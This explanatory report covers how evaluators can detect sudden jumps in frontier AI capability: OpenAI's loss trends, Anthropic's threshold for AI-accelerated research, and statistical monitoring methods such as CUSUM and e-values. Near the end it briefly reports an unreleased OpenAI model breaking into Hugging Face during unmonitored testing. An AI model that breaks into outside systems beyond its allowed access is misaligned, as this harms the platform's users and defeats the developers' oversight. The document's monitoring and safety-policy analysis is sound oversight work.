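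gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that the flat stretch explains the steep one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then made use of computing power that had been growing in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large training run, since outside estimates put these at three to four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

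The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 between 2022 and 2026, an average of only about 0.05 a year. The recent drop could be a return to a long-run trend of roughly that slope after a period of slower progress. In that case, loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. If OpenAI's research has become faster, loss should continue to fall by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's next internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November. One more model can't show which explanation is right, because a backlog could take several training runs to use up.

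Another objection is that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to divide a text into fewer and longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If it uses 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An error of that size would hide real progress in 2024 and make the earlier slope look too flat. Correcting it would lower the ratio from seven to perhaps four or five. But the tokenizer changed almost two years before the breakpoint, so it can't have created the bend in 2026.

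OpenAI also admits that its sample of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. Because all the models predict the same text, much of the sampling error cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. The remaining error would scatter the points around the trend, but would be unlikely to lower the loss of one new model after another. A more worrying possibility is that OpenAI's recent training data contained more code like its own, which would make newer models better at predicting the sample without improving them as much on other text. Repeating the measurement on other kinds of text would show whether this had happened.

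*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly, but the comparison supports the idea that OpenAI's curve bends sharply in large part because its earlier progress was slow.

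### Why benchmark scores did not bend with the loss

If pretraining suddenly improved several times as fast, one might expect a break in benchmark scores, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index, METR's composite measure, has one in early 2026. The AECI break came earlier and only in Anthropic's models. Techkoll describes a December 5 note in which METR researchers offered a possible explanation. They stressed that such notes receive less review than METR's full reports.

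Their explanation is that benchmark scores depend on at least two things. One is how well the pretrained model predicts text. The other is how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, check its work or try another approach. ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both, while loss measures only the first. The researchers believe the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models.

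The earlier data make this plausible. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models barely improved in loss, except for the unusually large GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the ECI of its best models rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Something other than pretraining must have produced most of that 29-point gain. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as ECI but almost no change in loss.

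The explanation has a consequence that isn't in METR's note, as Techkoll reports it. If better pretraining began adding more to scores in 2026 but total scores kept rising at the old rate, gains from using output tokens must have slowed. Otherwise, lower loss must have only a small or delayed effect on benchmarks. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing OpenAI's models with little or no room to reason. If the explanation is right and lower loss has a substantial effect, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026.

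Loss could also help with the dispute over Anthropic. Reinforcement learning raises AECI scores without lowering loss much, so if AECI scores started rising faster in October 2025 but loss didn't start falling faster then, that would suggest the gains came after pretraining. This would fit nostalgebraist's explanation but wouldn't rule out AI assistance, because AI can also help researchers improve reinforcement learning.

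### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
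- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A threshold short of full automation matters because AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In an earlier dispute over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected in its review that the company's argument had overlooked this possibility.

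Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had boosted its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

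The AECI scores don't settle the question. If the true ratio follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9 and METR's upper limit of 2.8, it has about a 40% chance of exceeding two. That figure accounts only for errors in the models' scores. Other assumptions about task difficulty can move the ratio to 1.1 or 2.9. Either would give a clear answer, but the data don't strongly favour one over the other.

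The ratio could be lower under the policy's baseline, which is the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI helped much. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 10% above its average for that period, a ratio of 1.9 would become 1.7.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI assistance alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. That would miss Anthropic's threshold on a strict reading, in which AI itself has to double the pace. But as Cotra summarises the policy, it requires only that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. It also counts an acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. On that looser reading, the company could meet the threshold even if the argument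 over reinforcement learning remains unsettled.

OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common safety limits based on loss and other measurements, and hold back at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. A limit on loss alone would have barely restrained OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when its models improved mainly in ways other than lower loss. It would have become restrictive in 2026, although ECI shows no change of pace that year.

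## How should an evaluator test and monitor for a jump?

An evaluator who suspects a jump should make the main choices before seeing the result, and rule out explanations that are easy to check before running expensive tests. The evaluator can then use the same noise estimates to monitor new scores. How readily the evaluator should raise an alarm depends on how often real jumps happen and how bad it would be to miss one.

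### Seven steps

1. Write down the question, the benchmark, the scoring rule and the smallest gain that matters. An evaluator who chooses these after seeing the scores can pick whichever benchmark moved most, and the p-value will be too small.
2. Measure the noise floor, which is how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. All the later steps compare the gain with this figure.
3. Test both models on the same questions under the same conditions, rerunning the old model if anything has changed. This cheaply removes differences in difficulty and setup.
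4. Score several checkpoints on each side of the suspected jump. A lucky score will usually fall back, and the developer has often saved these checkpoints anyway.
5. Train more seeds of both recipes if the budget allows, because one run of each can't show whether the new recipe would produce the gain again.
6. Test for a break, using cut-offs simulated from the noise estimates. The test needs the data from the earlier steps.
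7. Confirm the gain on fresh questions, preferably written after the model's training data was collected. This checks for leaked answers and for luck with the original questions.

Some claims need fewer steps. A customer choosing between two finished models can skip the extra seeds, and someone comparing two releases may have no neighbouring checkpoints to score.

Choosing a less noisy benchmark in step 1 can save work later. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 MMLU subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full set of 57, and that using only those 16 improved decisions about training data by 2.6 percentage points. They also suggest that a low ratio may reveal faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but chance alone would put about seven there, so this is weak evidence. An evaluator who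 selects subjects this way should use only older models' scores, because selecting subjects on which the new model did well would create a jump.

Fresh questions also give a fairer estimate of the size of the gain. If the true gain is only one standard error, the measured gain will pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors about 17% of the time, and when it does, it will be about 2.5 times the true gain. The confirmation test also has to be large enough. In the earlier example of a rise from 62% to 66% on 500 questions, confirming a true four-point gain with 80% power would take about 680 fresh questions.

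### How many seeds?

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of training runs needed for each recipe is about:

seeds per recipe = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise / effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (noise / effect)²

The noise is the standard deviation across seeds. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the factor of two accounts for noise in both recipes. To detect a two-point gain with one point of noise, the evaluator needs 3.9 runs of each recipe, rounded up to four. Detecting a one-point gain would take 16 runs of each. For 90% power the multiplier is 21, which reproduces the earlier estimate of about 40 runs for the Greek models.

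The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the noise. If the evaluator must also estimate the noise from the same few runs, a *t*-test with four seeds per recipe has only about 65% power. Power rises to 79% with five seeds and 88% with six.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the noise before calculating how many are needed. But with ten seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the required number of seeds could be anywhere from half to more than three times the calculated number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that error rates can also be wrong when the data break a test's assumptions, as happens with runs that either fail or succeed, like those in the addition experiments.

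### When nobody can repeat the run

A developer usually trains a frontier model once. With one run of each recipe and a known seed standard deviation, an observed gain has to exceed 2.8 times that standard deviation to be significant. A true gain has to be about four times the standard deviation for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The noise level has to come from somewhere else, usually smaller models. One way to borrow it is to assume that seed variance and checkpoint noise keep the same ratio as models grow:

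seed noise (large) = checkpoint noise (large) × seed noise (small) / checkpoint noise (small)

Suppose the small models have a seed standard deviation of 0.8 points and a checkpoint standard deviation of 0.5, and the large run has a checkpoint standard deviation of 0.3. If seed noise scales with checkpoint noise, the large run's estimated seed standard deviation is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.48 points, so a gain of more than 1.3 points would be significant.

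The evidence for this assumption is limited because Heineman and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise only in models with a billion parameters. The assumption could fail for a skill that the large model is barely able to learn, since the same model trained with another seed might not learn it at all.

It therefore makes sense to report how much noise would overturn the conclusion. For example, a four-point gain between two single runs stays significant unless the standard deviation across seeds exceeds about 1.4 points. Readers who distrust the borrowed estimate can still compare that threshold with any other evidence they have about seed noise.

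### Watching scores as they arrive

An evaluator who runs a separate 5% test on every new checkpoint will get a false alarm about once every 20 checkpoints. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL, gives the average time to a false alarm as one divided by the false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checkpoints and 64% after 20. If the evaluator instead retests all the data collected so far after each new score, the risk grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still reaches about 25% after 20 tests.

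Factories have long had the same problem when monitoring production, and one of their solutions is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The version that Manna and colleagues used looks for a break in a finished series. The monitoring version updates a running total *S* after each score:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*), with an alarm when *S* exceeds *h*

Here *z* is the gap between the score and its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Subtracting *k* makes the total drift back towards zero when nothing has changed, while small but persistent gains still add up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* is half the size of the shift the evaluator wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

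In this invented series, the noise has a standard deviation of one point, and ability rises above the old trend at checkpoint 5.

| Checkpoint | Expected score | Actual score | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 59.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 61.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
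| 8 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

With *h* = 5, the alarm comes at checkpoint 11. No single score is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its expected value, so testing each score separately at the 5% level would not have detected the change. The total was last zero at checkpoint 4, which correctly suggests that the change began at checkpoint 5.

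According to JMP, another statistics software maker, a two-sided chart (one that detects both rises and falls) with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 gives a false alarm about every 465 observations and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten. The rule above detects only rises, so its false alarms should come about half as often. SigmaXL shows that starting *S* at 2.5 instead of zero cuts the average detection time to 6.35 observations if the shift is present from the start, and makes false alarms on the two-sided chart only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 observations. The higher starting value would suit a developer who has just changed the training data and has a specific reason to expect a jump.

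These figures assume independent errors and a known noise level. If the noise estimate is 20% too low, false alarms in either direction come about every 90 observations instead of every 465. Monitoring 30 independent benchmarks would produce a false alarm about every 15 checkpoints even with a perfect noise estimate, so the evaluator would need to raise *h* or monitor the benchmarks' average instead.

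CUSUM's alarms also depend on how the expected score is set. If ability follows a random walk, scores will eventually drift away from any fixed trend, and CUSUM will raise an alarm even if there was no break. Using forecasts from the Kalman filter described earlier avoids this, but the filter soon adapts to a jump, and later scores no longer differ much from its forecasts. In the earlier random-walk-plus-noise example, a lasting four-point jump would typically push *S* only to about 4.9, just short of an alarm. With a fixed trend, the same jump would raise an alarm at the second score.

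### Tests that allow constant checking

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of *ever* raising one, however often the evaluator looks at the data. Many of them use an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator who raises an alarm only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. To look for a rise of one standard deviation in normally distributed scores, the evaluator updates the e-value with:

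new e-value = old e-value × e^(*z* − 0.5)

In the series above, the e-value falls to 0.2 by checkpoint 4 and reaches 20.1 at checkpoint 10, just enough for an alarm. Its logarithm changes by *z* − 0.5 at each checkpoint, like the CUSUM total, but never resets to zero, so the e-value reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After 100 uneventful checkpoints, a shift of one standard deviation would typically take about another 100 to detect. Splitting the starting dollar among bets that begin at different checkpoints reduces this delay and keeps the 5% limit.

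Another way to limit the total risk of a false alarm is to give each successive test a smaller share of it. Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) use this approach in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* to detect changes in a model's stream of training data. A saved checkpoint predicts the data that arrive after it, and a sudden change in the quality of its predictions suggests that the data have changed. With a total risk of 5% and their usual settings, the false-alarm rate is 0.05% for the first test and 0.018% for the hundredth. The rates add up to no more than 5%, but later tests need stronger evidence. The method detects changes in data rather than ability, but an evaluator could divide the risk among tests of benchmark scores in the same way.

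Titsias and colleagues found that their method did better than a version of Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007. The Bayesian method has a different advantage, which is that after each score it gives the probability of a break. It keeps a list of possible dates for the latest break and updates the probability of each according to how well it predicted the new score.

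For example, suppose that breaks happen at 2% of checkpoints, noise has a standard deviation of one point, and break sizes have a standard deviation of five. A score three points above the trend raises the probability of a break from 2% to about 23%. If the next score is also three points above the trend, the probability rises to about 95%. If the next score returns to the trend instead, the probability falls to about 3%. The evaluator has to choose the 2% and the typical break size, and different choices can change the resulting probability a lot after only one or two scores.

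### What an alarm means

More than half of a test's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is 5%. Suppose 5% of suspected jumps are real and the test has 80% power. Among 1,000 suspected jumps, 50 are real and the test detects 40 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the other 950, or about 48. So 40 of the 88 alarms, or 46%, are correct.

A confirmation test on new data with the same error rates would raise the share of detected jumps that are real to 93%, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But only 64% of real jumps would pass both tests. If the evaluator is judging the training recipe, new questions wouldn't make the errors fully independent, because both tests would use the same lucky or unlucky training run.

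Whether 46% is good enough depends on what happens next. It is too low for announcing a breakthrough but may be more than enough to justify further safety tests. An evaluator who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should investigate when:

probability that the jump is real > cost of a needless check / (cost of a needless check + cost of a miss)

If missing a real jump is 100 times as bad as a needless check, a suspected jump is worth investigating once the probability that it is real reaches 1%. The table shows what this rule implies, assuming that 5% of suspected jumps are real, real jumps are 2.8 standard errors in size, and only rises matter.

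| Cost of a miss, in needless checks | Alarm level, in standard errors | False alarms per 1,000 suspected jumps | Real jumps missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 49 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 199 | 1 |

For a dangerous capability, the usual threshold of 1.96 could therefore be much too strict. Evaluators can also set the CUSUM alarm level by weighing costs, which the software company SAS calls economic design.

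*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. That is expensive for a check that usually finds nothing, but OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

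OpenAI acted on weaker evidence with its next model, Astra, pausing work in August 2026 because the model *might* have reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had led the company to conclude that Astra had reached that level. A developer can require less evidence for temporary precautions than for its final judgement.

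### How often developers test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a jump its evaluations miss doesn't trigger the deadline.

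Anthropic also says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is understandable, because a test can become too easy for models within months, but it conflicts with the first step of the procedure above. A developer could still commit to tests and cut-offs at the start of each training run. The threshold on the pace of progress is more precise. Its baseline must cover at least three generations of models, so one unusual release affects it less.

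The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. Developers run the light tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, based on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development. They must carry out a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market, and sooner if the light tests give cause for concern. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) also separated preliminary from comprehensive assessments. This design makes statistical sense if the light tests have a low alarm threshold, because a full assessment can catch their false alarms but can't detect a jump that never triggers it.

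Trigger points based only on training compute would miss some jumps. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework update that it could sometimes improve models without a major new training run, and that it was building automated evaluations to keep up, alongside slower expert investigations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

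A developer needs a larger safety margin when tests are further apart. The EU code calls for a margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for later improvements in capability, but leaves its size to the developer. Suppose a developer has to act before a model reaches 70% on a test of some dangerous skill. Scores have a standard error of two points and rise by 1.5 points a month, and the next test is four months away. The developer should allow 3.3 points for measurement error, which covers 95% of cases, and six points for progress before the next test, so it should act at about 61%. If scores rose twice as fast, the developer would have to increase the margin from 9.3 points to 15.3 or test every two months instead of every four.
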